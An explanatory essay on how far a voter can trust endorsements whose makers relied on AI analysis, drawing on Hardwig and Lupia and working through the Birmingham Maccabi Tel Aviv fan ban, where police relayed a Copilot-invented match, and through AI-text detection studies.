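# Trusting endorsements when the endorser relied on AI analysis

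## Why people rely on endorsements, and what changes when the endorser relies on AI

An endorsement is a public statement by a person or body that others should accept a claim, an analysis or a policy. Voters, officials and editors rely on endorsements because they lack the time and training to settle most policy questions themselves. Suppose a voter must decide on a housing bill that would allow small apartment blocks on lots now restricted to single houses. A tenants' association she has followed for years announces that the bill will lower rents, and she believes it without having read the bill or any study of rents. The association's policy analyst, who had two days to prepare the statement, asked an AI system about the bill's effect on rents, found the answer sensible, and copied its main finding into the press release.

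The association is an *intermediary*, a person or body whose endorsement others rely on because they cannot judge the matter themselves. The voter shows *deference*, which means accepting a claim because a source says so, without judging the grounds for it. The analyst also deferred, to the AI, and the association deferred to the analyst. Together they form a *chain of deference*, a series of people or bodies that each accept a claim because the one before accepted it. To *evaluate* a claim is to test it against evidence or reasoning that does not come from its source, in a way that could lead to its rejection. To *relay* a claim is to pass it on without evaluating it. The analyst relayed *AI analysis*, which is any finding, summary, forecast or recommendation that an AI system produces and that someone uses as grounds for an endorsement. He may have read the answer attentively, but he did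 not evaluate it, because he compared it with nothing outside itself.

### Why deference can be reasonable

The voter looks careless by Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that nobody can live up to that maxim. He believed, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, but he had no evidence for any of this. He could imagine collecting the evidence for one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

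In Hardwig's argument, person A has evidence for a claim. Person B has none, but has good reasons to think that A does. Hardwig holds that B's belief in the claim is rational even if B could never carry out A's inquiry, could not assess its merits and might not understand A's explanation of it. If we deny this, he says, we must call a very large share of the beliefs in any complex culture irrational, and we imply that people become less rational as their culture learns more.

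B's reasons are unusual, though, because they concern A rather than the claim. Learning that the association has studied the housing bill does not strengthen the case for it. The voter has learned only that somebody has, in Hardwig's words, "conducted the inquiry necessary to have evidence". Some philosophers would call that evidence for the claim too, and Hardwig does not insist on the label. His point is that B's reasons depend on A's, so a chain of deference is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. B can also be reasonable and still go wrong, since Hardwig grants that a layperson may have good reasons to believe an expert who has no good reasons for the belief.

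The voter could perhaps read up on housing herself, but Hardwig argues that a person who tried to do this on every question would end up with crude and untested beliefs. She could ask other experts about the first one, which helps, but she would then be relying on them as well. Hardwig does allow her to refuse an expert who has a stake in the outcome, who is lying or hiding a mistake, or who is covering for colleagues. Such charges carry more weight with laypeople than among experts, because experts can test each other's arguments directly.

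Experts routinely defer to one another. Hardwig gives the example of a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom, he says, would not know how a given number in it was produced. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. By that standard, the association's analyst was not unusual in relying on work he had not done. But somebody in the physics collaboration had done each piece of the work and could defend it to the others.

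In a second paper, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig added that B must trust A's character as well as A's competence. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) reports Hardwig's definition of a trustworthy person as one who reports her beliefs on a subject truthfully, competently and conscientiously. Hardwig thought that self-interest often could not replace character among scientists, because colleagues catch cheats too rarely and deal with each other too few times. Kappel finds a gap in this account, because trust seems unnecessary if B has good reasons to believe that A has done the work. He is more interested in the case where B lacks such reasons but has no sign that anything is wrong, which is roughly the voter's position. Kappel argues that trust can still ground knowledge in this case if it discriminates between sources and is withdrawn when reasons for doubt appear. Learning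 that an endorser had copied an answer from an AI system would plausibly be such a reason.

### What a voter needs from a speaker

The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when an uninformed voter can learn from a speaker who is free to lie. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out their model, in which the speaker tells the voter that one of two options is "better" or "worse" for her. She assigns a probability *c* to their having common interests and a probability *k* to the speaker's knowing something she does not. Without outside help, the speaker can persuade her only if *c* is above one half and *k* is above zero. Outside forces can make up for doubts about the speaker: a penalty for lying, a chance that someone verifies the statement, or a visible sacrifice that the speaker must make to speak. These conditions determine whether she believes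 him. To choose as she would have with more information, she must also judge his knowledge and interests correctly, unless she already knows enough without him.

Lupia tested the idea on a California ballot with five competing insurance initiatives and more than $80 million of campaign spending. He used an exit poll to compare well-informed voters, badly informed voters who knew about the endorsements, and badly informed voters who did not. He concluded that people who lack the details can still vote competently. But Kuklinski (2001), in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence*, notes that some critics think American politics gives voters much less help than advocates of such shortcuts claim.

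A telephone experiment with 1,464 respondents examined what makes an endorsement persuasive. Interviewers told some respondents that a talk show host, Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. They also asked respondents how much they thought the host knew about the subject and how often they agreed with him. Lupia interprets the results to mean that respondents were persuaded when they thought the host was knowledgeable and shared their views, and that shared ideology mattered only through its effect on those perceptions. Respondents could not observe what the host really knew.

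When an endorser relies on AI, the weak point is whether it knows what the voter presumes it to know. The tenants' association still wants what the voter wants and believes what it told her, and none of Hardwig's grounds for refusing an expert applies to it. But it lacks the knowledge she presumes it to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* says that a hearer ordinarily credits a speaker with justification or knowledge, within the limits of the competence she presumes the speaker to have. Hardwig's 1991 paper divides this presumption into parts, which Kappel lists: the hearer believes that the speaker is sincere, is in a position to have good reasons, and does have them when she thinks she does. The association is sincere, and its analyst may well know what a good rent study looks like, but he has mistaken a conclusion and the fluent paragraph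 under it for reasons.

In the model, the voter's estimate of *k* has not changed, but the association now knows only what the AI's answer contains. The endorsement therefore persuades her as much as before. Lupia and McCubbins allowed for such a gap between estimated and actual knowledge in their laboratory tests. Subjects earned a dollar for each coin toss they called correctly, and they heard advice from someone whose knowledge and interests depended on hidden die rolls. For one set of trials, the model predicts that subjects will be persuaded but will not make a reasoned choice.

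The outside forces help unevenly. A penalty for lying does not apply to an honest mistake. It might make the association more careful beforehand, but that effect is not in the model, where the speaker's knowledge is fixed before he speaks. Visible effort becomes a less reliable sign, because an AI system can draft in minutes the kind of forty-page briefing that used to suggest someone had spent weeks on housing. Verification still works, since it can expose an error as readily as a lie. But as the philosopher Alvin Goldman argued, a second group that merely repeats the first adds little.

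None of this makes the claim about rents false. The AI answer may be better than anything one analyst could have written in two days, and a small association may never have read the studies in the years before it had AI either. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that the newest research systems compare findings across several sources and revise their work when they meet conflicts. The same paper calls false or misleading statements a persistent problem, and one that is hard to spot because wrong answers can sound as coherent and authoritative as right ones. The voter's reasons for trusting the association, its record and its loyalties, tell her very little about which kind of answer the analyst received. (Whether a reliable AI system could itself count as the knowledgeable end of the chain is in dispute among philosophers.)

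### Finding, summarising and judging

An analyst can use AI in different ways. He might ask it to find studies of zoning reform and then read them himself. He can then evaluate the claim, but the system may have missed relevant studies. If it returned six studies that found falling rents and missed two that did not, reading the six carefully will not reveal the omission.

He might instead ask the system to *summarise* the studies, and read only the summary. He then also depends on the system for what the studies say. A result about new buildings near train stations can turn into a result about rents in general. A summary of research has to keep established fact, inference, opinion and speculation distinct, and Marchal and colleagues observe that current models often confuse them. He can still open the original studies.

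In the opening example, the endorser asked the system to judge whether the bill would lower rents. The system then determined which studies mattered, how far they applied to this city, and what to do where they disagreed. According to Marchal and colleagues, how current models weigh conflicting sources remains largely opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how the system gets from input to output. Asking the system to explain itself does not fully solve this. The paper cites evidence that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story for an answer already determined.

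In practice, these jobs overlap. A system asked for "the most relevant studies" has to judge relevance, and if its summary gives one study a paragraph and another a clause, it is already weighing them. Still, the public learns almost nothing from an endorser's statement that staff used AI "for research" unless it also knows which of these jobs the system did.

A separate question is whether an analyst who did not check the analysis could have done so. Hardwig noticed the same difference among scientists, whose results rest on work they have not verified and often could not, if only because of time and expense. Suppose the AI answer cites four studies that anyone can download, but the analyst never opened them. The analyst could have checked the analysis, and an afternoon spent reading the studies would bring the endorsement's value much closer to what the voter already assumes it to be.

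Suppose instead that the answer rests on a statistical forecast the analyst cannot check, because he has no training in such methods, the data belong to a private company, or it concerns a situation with no precedent. Telling him to be more careful will not help. He can find someone who is able to check the forecast, say openly that nobody has checked it, or withhold the endorsement.

Evaluating a claim does not require retracing how someone arrived at it, so the output of an opaque system may still be checkable. If the system predicts that rents will fall by 4 percent, the analyst can compare the figure with what happened in cities that passed similar bills, without knowing how the system produced it. Whether an analysis can be checked also depends on who is checking it, since a housing economist may be able to test in a day what the association's analyst could not test in a year.

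### Four kinds of intermediary

How much the voter loses also depends on what she thought the intermediary had done before speaking, which varies with the kind of intermediary. The descriptions here are of common expectations, which some newsrooms, groups and offices fail to meet with or without AI.

Readers expect a journalist to have seen the document, spoken to the people concerned and asked someone who disagrees. They can trust a journalist whose politics they don't share because they count on rivals and the people in the story to expose mistakes. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9 percent of US news articles are partly or wholly AI-generated. That estimate doesn't show how many articles went unverified, because a journalist can check the facts in AI-written text or repeat an unchecked AI summary in their own words.

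People trust an advocacy group mainly because it shares their interests. They expect it to have read the bill looking for any clause that would hurt people like them. A general AI answer about average rents can be accurate and still miss such a clause.

When an agency official endorses a finding, the public presumes that the agency followed a procedure in which staff with the relevant training examined its own data by an established method and a superior could send the work back. If the staff adopted an AI forecast at the first step, every later signature may be genuine, but the forecast may never have been independently tested.

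Party experts speak first to colleagues and second to voters, and both expect them to have worked out what a proposal would do and whether that fits the party's aims. Elected politicians depend heavily on these experts. Lupia points out that legislatures face hundreds or thousands of bills and leave the fact-finding to committees, which leave it to civil servants and experts, so most legislators, like voters, rely on shortcuts to decide most bills. An AI answer that one adviser accepts can therefore pass through a committee, a party recommendation and a newspaper report before it reaches voters. They may then count several endorsements of a claim that nobody has evaluated.

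## Tracing an endorsement back to whoever evaluated the claim

The voter in the opening example hears the claim about rents from the tenants' association, but several people handled it before it reached her. To judge the endorsement, she has to find out which of them, if any, evaluated the claim. She can rarely do this alone. Usually somebody inside the organisation has to answer questions from a reporter, an official or an inspector.

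### The procedure

The first step is to split the endorsement into separate claims. For example, the association might state in its press release that the bill will lower rents, that it will not make evictions easier, and that 40 cities have passed similar laws. The rent claim came from an AI answer, but the number of cities may come from a newspaper, and the association's lawyer may have read the eviction clauses herself. If she did, the association can truthfully say yes when a reporter asks whether anyone checked the press release, but the reporter still won't know whether anyone checked the rent claim.

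The next step is to list, for each claim, who received it from whom, back to the earliest source anyone can identify. It helps to record the wording at each step, because claims change as people pass them on. If two people got the claim from the same place, drawing both lines back to that place shows that they are repeating one source, even though they may sound like two witnesses.

The next step is to mark each link as *evaluated*, *partly checked* or *relayed*. A link is partly checked if the person who received the claim tested only some of it or something close to it, for example by confirming that the cited studies exist without reading what they found. The mark describes what one person did with one claim, so the lawyer can evaluate the eviction claim and relay the rent claim. In most cases, you can choose the mark by asking the person what they compared the claim with and what result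 would have made them take it out. If nobody can answer, the link counts as relayed until a record of a check turns up.

The final step is to work backwards from the public statement to the last person who could have rejected the claim on independent grounds. That person needed evidence from outside the chain, or a practical way to get it, and the authority to remove the claim or hold back the statement. If they used these to test the claim, the endorsement is as strong as their test, however many people repeated the claim afterwards. If they didn't, the search continues back to a link marked "evaluated". If there is no such link, the claim is only as reliable as its original source, which for the rent claim is the AI system's answer.

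### The Birmingham ban

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv at Villa Park in Birmingham. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which the city council convenes to advise on safety at sports grounds, had banned Maccabi's fans from the match. The group relied on West Midlands Police, who recommended that away fans get no tickets. The police relied heavily on their account of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Much of the account they later put in writing was wrong, and part of it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

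Two inquiries have reconstructed how the force built its case. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. It is a letter giving the preliminary views of Sir Andy Cooke, then Chief Inspector of Constabulary, who headed the body that inspects police forces in England and Wales. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) followed a month later, after MPs had questioned the police twice and reviewed recordings of the advisory group's meetings.

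The force's case for the ban, including what it added after the decision, contained at least five claims with different histories:

- the match would attract large protests;
- some people in Birmingham were threatening Maccabi fans;
- Maccabi fans had attacked Muslims in Amsterdam;
- Jewish groups in Birmingham shared the general concern about the match;
- Maccabi had last visited the UK to play West Ham United in London.

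The claim about threats had a solid source. In early September the force received what it rated as high-confidence intelligence about local tension over the match, and it also learned of calls for people to "arm themselves". Cooke was satisfied that the force had recognised that the match was high-risk, and the Home Affairs Committee agreed that the risk was real. An error in one claim therefore doesn't weaken the evidence for the others, which is a good reason to separate the claims before tracing their sources.

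### Following the invented fixture

In a written report to the advisory group for its meeting on 24 October, the force stated that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

One interviewee from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the statement came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a falsehood that an AI system makes up and presents as fact. In August 2026 the IOPC, the watchdog that investigates police conduct, said it was examining an allegation that a staff member who researched the match took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing afterwards to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog did not name West Ham, but its account seems to fit that fixture. If so, the staff member allegedly relayed Copilot's statement.

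The silver commander, who was in charge of the tactical plan, prepared the written report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure, with its own commander for this operation, that could have tested the report's contents. Cooke found that some of the information never went through that structure and that the intelligence commander took no part in preparing the report. He concluded that the force had therefore not properly validated all the material. He did not say which items had skipped the structure, so the fixture may or may not have been one of them. Either way, the fixture stayed in the report and was still there when the most senior level of the force appears to have approved it, so both links were relayed.

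The chair of the advisory group had asked the police for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The group still had to check whether the report met that standard, and the Home Affairs Committee found that it had not challenged the police evidence enough. The committee accepted that members would not want to second-guess a partner organisation, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The results of West Ham's matches were also on the public record.

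Someone leaked the force's report, and *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about parts of it. The Dutch police did not recognise some of its claims about Amsterdam. The newspaper's inquiry was an evaluation because it went to a source outside the chain and could have shown that the report was accurate.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that on 1 December Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, read the passage about the fixture aloud and told MPs that West Ham had never played Maccabi. On the date given, West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0. He said that Maccabi's last match in England had been at Chelsea, and that he had been there. Lord Mann had therefore evaluated the claim, but more than five weeks after the advisory group received it.

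Mann also noticed that anyone who tried to use the claim would have exposed it. It survived partly because nobody needed to use it. If Maccabi fans had come to London two years earlier, an officer planning for Birmingham would naturally ask the Metropolitan Police how the fans had behaved. The officer could also have asked about real matches at Chelsea, Stoke and Dundalk in Ireland. According to Cooke, the force spoke only to the Dutch police and apparently not to forces elsewhere that had policed Maccabi's more recent European matches.

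The members of the advisory group were the last people who could have rejected the fixture before the match, and any of them could have looked it up. Inside the force, the silver commander and the senior officers who approved the report could have looked it up too. None of these people needed to understand how Copilot works to do so. On the published evidence, the claim reached the advisory group with no support beyond Copilot's output.

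### Rank, signatures and the number of reviewers

An outsider who saw only the paperwork would have found this hard to believe. The report came from a specialist command team with senior approval, and several bodies reviewed the force's work. But a job title shows what someone is qualified or entitled to do, and leaves open whether they did it this time. A signature can mean that the signer tested the contents, read them, or simply trusts the colleague who wrote them, and it looks the same in each case. Extra reviewers help only if at least one of them compares the claim with something outside the document. Each may assume that somebody else has done so. (How often people catch AI errors when they do look is a separate matter, on which there are experiments.)

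Chief Constable Craig Guildford opened his evidence to the Home Affairs Committee in December by telling MPs that the command team were all fully accredited and very familiar with policing football. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to trust their judgement about crowds, but it is not evidence that they had checked a date.

Senior endorsers can even make it less likely that anyone evaluates a claim. The force sent an unusually large and senior group of officers to the advisory group's meetings. Cooke warned against underestimating the combined effect of this and several other actions, including the forceful terms in which officers put their case. He thought the force's emphasis had left the group "little or no option" but to agree. A council official who doubts a figure has to say so in front of several senior police officers who all appear to accept it, although they may all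 have got it from the same document.

The elected Police and Crime Commissioner, Simon Foster, was responsible for holding the force to account. The police briefed him several times, and he read documents about the disorder in Amsterdam. He raised no concerns about the evidence when he wrote to MPs on 20 November. On 1 December he told them that he was "satisfied" with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, although he was still making inquiries. The Home Affairs Committee noticed that in the same session he had quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted the force's account. So he had independent grounds for rejecting some of the claims, but he deferred to the chief constable.

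A real review may also have covered something other than the claim it is cited to support. The force asked the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, to review its intelligence and its decision. The unit's review is dated 21 October, two days before the date on the written report that contained the invented fixture. The fact that national experts reviewed the force's intelligence therefore doesn't show that they approved that report.

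*Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26* (Joyce, 2026), from the force's internal auditors, gave "reasonable assurance" that the force's systems of governance and control were good and generally worked. Joyce stated that her team had done no assurance work on the Maccabi affair, and that she had taken account of what the inspectorate, the MPs and the force had done about it. She also based her conclusion on 27 completed audits of other matters, nine of which had found limited or minimal assurance. None of this is improper, but a reader who saw only the conclusion, issued five months after Cooke's letter, might think that an auditor had looked into the case and been reassured.

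It is better to ask a reviewer what they compared the claim with than to ask who reviewed it. Readers can't tell from "The chief constable signed it off" whether anyone checked the claim. An answer such as "The researcher looked up West Ham's results for November 2023" would have settled that.

### Whether the AI errors caused the ban

The football match that a chatbot invented could not have led to the ban on Israeli fans, because it entered the record with the written report, eight days after the ban. The advisory group decided on 16 October to advise a ban, and its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day to say that the club should give Maccabi no tickets. The group had heard two oral briefings from the police, on 7 and 16 October, and Cooke reviewed recordings of both. He found the silver commander's briefing on 7 October accurate in all important respects, apart from a discrepancy that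 another officer introduced about the burning of Palestinian flags. The briefing on 16 October did not contain the errors that later appeared in writing.

The IOPC stated in August 2026 that this report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The inspectorate's chronology rules that out for the decision of 16 October, but the statement could be true of a later one. After the public outcry, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", and the fans stayed banned. The written report may have helped to keep the ban in place. Even then, the West Ham sentence can hardly have contributed much, since the passage Mann read out mentions only that a match took place, with no suggestion of trouble.

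The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam, like the fixture, had come from a Copilot query, and that senior officers later repeated them to the advisory group and to MPs. Some of this material was circulating before the ban. On 9 October the group's chair had asked the police for a "slightly more clear rationale" for keeping away fans out, because some people had challenged the idea. The gold commander, who had overall charge of the operation, replied the next day. According to the committee, his letter contained questionable information about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

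The committee mentions three statements from that letter: that the Dutch had deployed 2,000 police, that "people were thrown into the river", and that the disorder was well organised and aimed at Muslim communities. It does not say which of them came from the search. The figure of 2,000 may not have come from there, since it matches the force's own record of what Dutch commanders had said. But at least some AI-generated claims reached the group's chair six days before the group decided.

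It is unclear whether the letter's errors made a difference. The police did not repeat them to the group on 16 October, but Cooke thought that they would have been in the minds of the gold and silver commanders when they settled on their recommendation. But the force was leaning towards a ban before it sent the letter. The gold commander had asked the group on 8 October to review whether away fans should attend, and on the same day the national football policing unit told the Home Office that a ban was the working assumption. Neither inquiry gives a date for the Copilot searches, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether they came before or after the force changed its mind. The safest conclusion is that AI output added to a case that the force was already making, as nothing published shows that the case began with it.

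### AI error and human exaggeration

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. Apart from the West Ham fixture, they all concerned Amsterdam.

| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers were deployed over several days | Dutch commanders said 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| More than 200 travelling fans were linked to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
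| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted some individuals. There was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and the Muslim residential areas are generally elsewhere |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down. Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver, along with damage to other taxis and scooters |
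| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

All but one of these statements exaggerate or distort something in the record, and they err in the same direction. The river claim goes further and presents a victim as an attacker. Cooke attributed the pattern to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. He found no sign that antisemitism, political interference or malice had influenced individual officers. Mann was harsher, and agreed when an MP asked whether the facts had changed to fit the decision. The Home Affairs Committee's view fell between theirs. It concluded that the police had selected evidence in a biased way to justify the ban. It saw no evidence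 of a conspiracy but could not rule out that political pressure had played a part.

At least one of the false figures came from a person. Guildford admitted to MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The origin of most of the others is harder to establish. The committee's passage on Copilot cites the exchange in which MPs asked Guildford about the 500–600 fans, the army links and the river, so the AI-generated claims are probably among these three. But the figure of several hundred attackers could also have arisen without AI. Mann thought that someone had added about 400 Israeli fans in a casino, whom the Dutch police had protected from an ambush, to a separate group of 50 to 70 who had been in an altercation with taxi drivers.

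Tracing an endorsement depends on records that people make at the time, and in this case they were missing for the most important conversation. On 1 October a West Midlands officer spoke to Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. Later accounts differ, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

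The marks help readers separate the origin of a claim from the reasons people accepted it. Copilot may have produced the river claim, but the force had read official Dutch reports that gave the reverse account. An officer who believed that Maccabi fans were unusually dangerous would have seen little reason to recheck the claim. The force had partly checked the claim about flags. Official Dutch reports confirmed a few incidents involving flags but did not support the crowd of 500–600. If the force had never used Copilot, the invented match would presumably not have appeared, but the figure of 5,000 officers still would have, and the force would still have chosen the worst version of each event.

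A claim about consultation was wrong, though AI is not known to have contributed to the error. The police told the advisory group on 7 October, and repeated in their written report, that Jewish community groups were among those who had raised concerns about the match. In December, Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara told MPs that local Jewish people had been consulted and favoured the ban. These statements were based on contact with the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity. Its representative had warned the force that he did not speak for the local community, and the force's own record shows that he predicted a ban "would not go down well". Tracing the claim back one step, to him, would have shown that the evidence pointed the other way. O'Hara apologised, and the Home Affairs Committee had no evidence that he had meant to mislead it.

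### Denials, the chief constable's retirement and the investigation

When MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham fixture on 1 December, he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it had come from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that a Google search had produced the error. On 12 January he wrote to correct himself, saying that the fixture had come from Copilot. He said he had learned this while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate, and that he had honestly believed his earlier answer, which was based on advice he had received.

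So the chief constable had passed on someone else's account of where the claim came from. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January, and concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. But other people in the force already knew by then, and MPs had first asked five weeks earlier. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It had also seen evidence that whoever used Copilot did so without authorisation. The force later suspended its use of the tool.

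Cooke's letter appeared on 14 January, and Guildford announced his retirement two days later. Foster, who could have dismissed him, said Guildford had acted with honour. Foster referred him to the watchdog the following Monday, and it confirmed an investigation the same day, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. Wood (2026) reported in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* that Guildford had left with almost £60,000.

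In September 2026 the inspectorate published a wider report on safety at public events, apparently the final product of the inspection that Cooke began. Professional Security's *Inspectors flag up public safety concerns at events* describes a 129-page report with 37 recommendations, mostly about crowd safety and gaps in the law, and does not mention the Birmingham case. Cooke had said his final report would return to some of the questions the case raised, including the presence of elected councillors on the advisory group.

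The conduct investigation had produced no findings by its latest update, on 26 August. The IOPC had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and had notified five people that it was investigating them. It sees an indication of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, a senior officer and the staff member, and is investigating two other officers for possible misconduct. The allegations follow the chain of endorsement quite closely. The staff member allegedly let inaccurate AI output go forward, the senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford may not have given such an influential document enough scrutiny. The IOPC has stressed that these notices may not lead to disciplinary proceedings, and legal responsibility for a wrong endorsement is a separate question.

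## Finding out whether the endorser used AI

Once a reporter has traced the rent claim to the association's analyst, she still has to learn where he got it. She can ask him, look for traces of AI in the press release, or run it through a detector. In the European Union, the law sometimes requires an AI label. The voter needs to know who did the analysis, but all of these methods work better for finding out who wrote the words.

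### How many endorsers use AI

Before looking at a particular text, it helps to know how often people in the endorser's line of work use AI. A 2025 survey of journalists by Radcliffe found that over half use AI to edit their work and about a third use it to generate text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) cites these results without giving the sample or the wording of the questions. The two categories also leave out the use that matters most here, which is relying on AI for analysis. For example, a journalist might ask an AI system whether a bill will lower rents and then write up the answer in her own words.

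Russell and colleagues instead studied published text, running 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It labelled 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mix of AI-generated and human-written passages. The combined rate matches the 9 percent estimate that Marchal and colleagues cite. It was 9.3 percent at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones, and it was higher in articles about health, science and technology than in those about crime and justice.

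Opinion articles are closer to endorsements, because they usually ask readers to accept a claim partly on the strength of the author's name. The same study examined 44,803 of them from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The share that Pangram flagged as wholly or partly AI-written rose from 0.1 percent in 2022 to 3.4 percent in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was about 4.5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for news articles in the same papers. Pangram hardly ever flagged veteran columnists. It most often flagged politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests, and Russell and colleagues attribute this to guests not having a newsroom's editorial support. Staff may also have drafted some of these pieces, in which case the flag would be evidence of the staff's AI use more than the named author's.

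Neither the survey nor the newspaper study covers the staff of advocacy groups, think tanks, government departments, consultancies or party research offices. The newspaper figures should not be applied to them, since a weather report and a policy briefing take very different work. Counting the AI tools an organisation has approved would not show whether its staff use AI either, since they may use it without authorisation, as apparently happened in Birmingham. A reader should therefore treat AI use by the tenants' association as a real possibility and look for evidence about the particular press release.

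### Traces in the text

ChatGPT often adds a tag to the links it provides, showing that the visitor came from ChatGPT. People who copy such a link into a document tend to copy the tag too. The tag is good evidence that someone found the page through ChatGPT, but that person may then have read the whole page. If the association's press release contains a tagged link to a study of rents, the reporter has learned that the analyst probably used AI to find the study, but not whether he used it to judge the bill.

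A reference to a study that does not exist is more serious than a wrong year or a dead link, which are common human mistakes. AI systems sometimes invent plausible titles and attribute them to real researchers, and such references have appeared in reports that consulting firms wrote for governments. A reader can check a suspicious reference by searching for the title, then looking through the journal's contents for that year and the supposed author's list of publications. If all three searches find nothing, the work very probably doesn't exist.

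If a cited study does not exist, the reporter does not need to prove that anyone used AI. Whoever cited the study passed on the citation without reading it, whether the citation came from a chatbot or a colleague. The invented West Ham match also showed that nobody had checked the sentence about it, weeks before the police force admitted where the sentence came from.

Checking that the author exists can also help. One of the newspapers in Russell and colleagues' sample, the *Argonaut*, consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. The researchers could find no details about any of its staff.

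These traces mostly reveal AI use by careless people. Anyone can delete a tag in a second, and an AI system that searches the web is likely to cite studies that exist. The absence of traces is therefore very weak evidence that the endorser didn't use AI.

### What a detector can and cannot show

A detector estimates from the wording how likely it is that an AI system produced a text. The first number to ask for is its *false positive rate*, the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. The company behind the detector Pangram reports a rate of 0.001 percent for news, while Jabarian and Imas tested it separately and found 0.08 percent. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1 percent. Two of that study's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, also wrote the technical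 report on Pangram, so the separate test and the check on old articles deserve more weight than the company's own figure.

An error rate of one in a thousand hardly affects the overall result. It would produce fewer than 200 false alarms among the 186,507 newspaper articles, and Pangram flagged about 17,000. The error rate matters more where AI use is rare. Pangram flagged about seven of every 1,000 news articles in the three national papers, and one of those seven could be a false alarm, so an editor who accused all seven writers could wrong one of them. That is why the study tells readers not to treat its results as findings about any individual journalist.

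The false positive rate also doesn't measure how much AI text goes undetected. When Russell and colleagues ran 1,000 of the articles through a second detector, GPTZero, it agreed with Pangram on 98.4 percent of the articles Pangram had labeled human but only 78.4 percent of those Pangram had labeled AI-generated. They think the gap probably comes from how the two tools treat mixed texts. They also had an AI model translate 300 articles into 12 other languages, and found that translation was far more likely to hide AI writing from the detector than to cause a false alarm.

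Even a perfect detector would leave the voter's question open, because writing and analysis are separate jobs. The association's analyst could have worked in any of these ways:

| What the analyst did | What a good detector would report | Did he evaluate the rent claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the AI's answer into the press release | AI-generated or mixed | No |
| Took the AI's answer and rewrote it himself | Human-written | No |
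| Tested the claim against rent data, then had AI draft the text | AI-generated or mixed | Yes |
| Tested the claim against rent data and wrote the text himself | Human-written | Yes |

AI text can also reach an article through someone the journalist quotes. Pangram classified one *Calexico Chronicle* story as human-written, but Russell and colleagues believe a quotation in it about school grounds was AI-generated, probably before it reached the reporter.

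A flag is still some reason for caution. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 of the flagged articles and 5 of the others, typically a fabricated quotation, a wrong statistic or a wrong date. The comparison can't show that AI caused the whole difference, because flagged articles come more often from small newspapers, which may have fewer people to check facts. Whatever the cause, a flag can help readers decide which articles to double-check.

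### How often endorsers say so themselves

The simplest method is to rely on the endorser to mention using AI. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any statement that AI had helped write them. Seven of the 200 articles, or 3.5 percent, included one.

They also report that 94 percent of the publishers did not disclose AI use, but this figure seems to count the newspapers that had no public policy allowing AI, which is different from failing to disclose it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions, and 2 prohibited it. At the two that prohibited it, a flagged article could mean that someone broke the rule, that AI text came in from outside, or that the detector was wrong.

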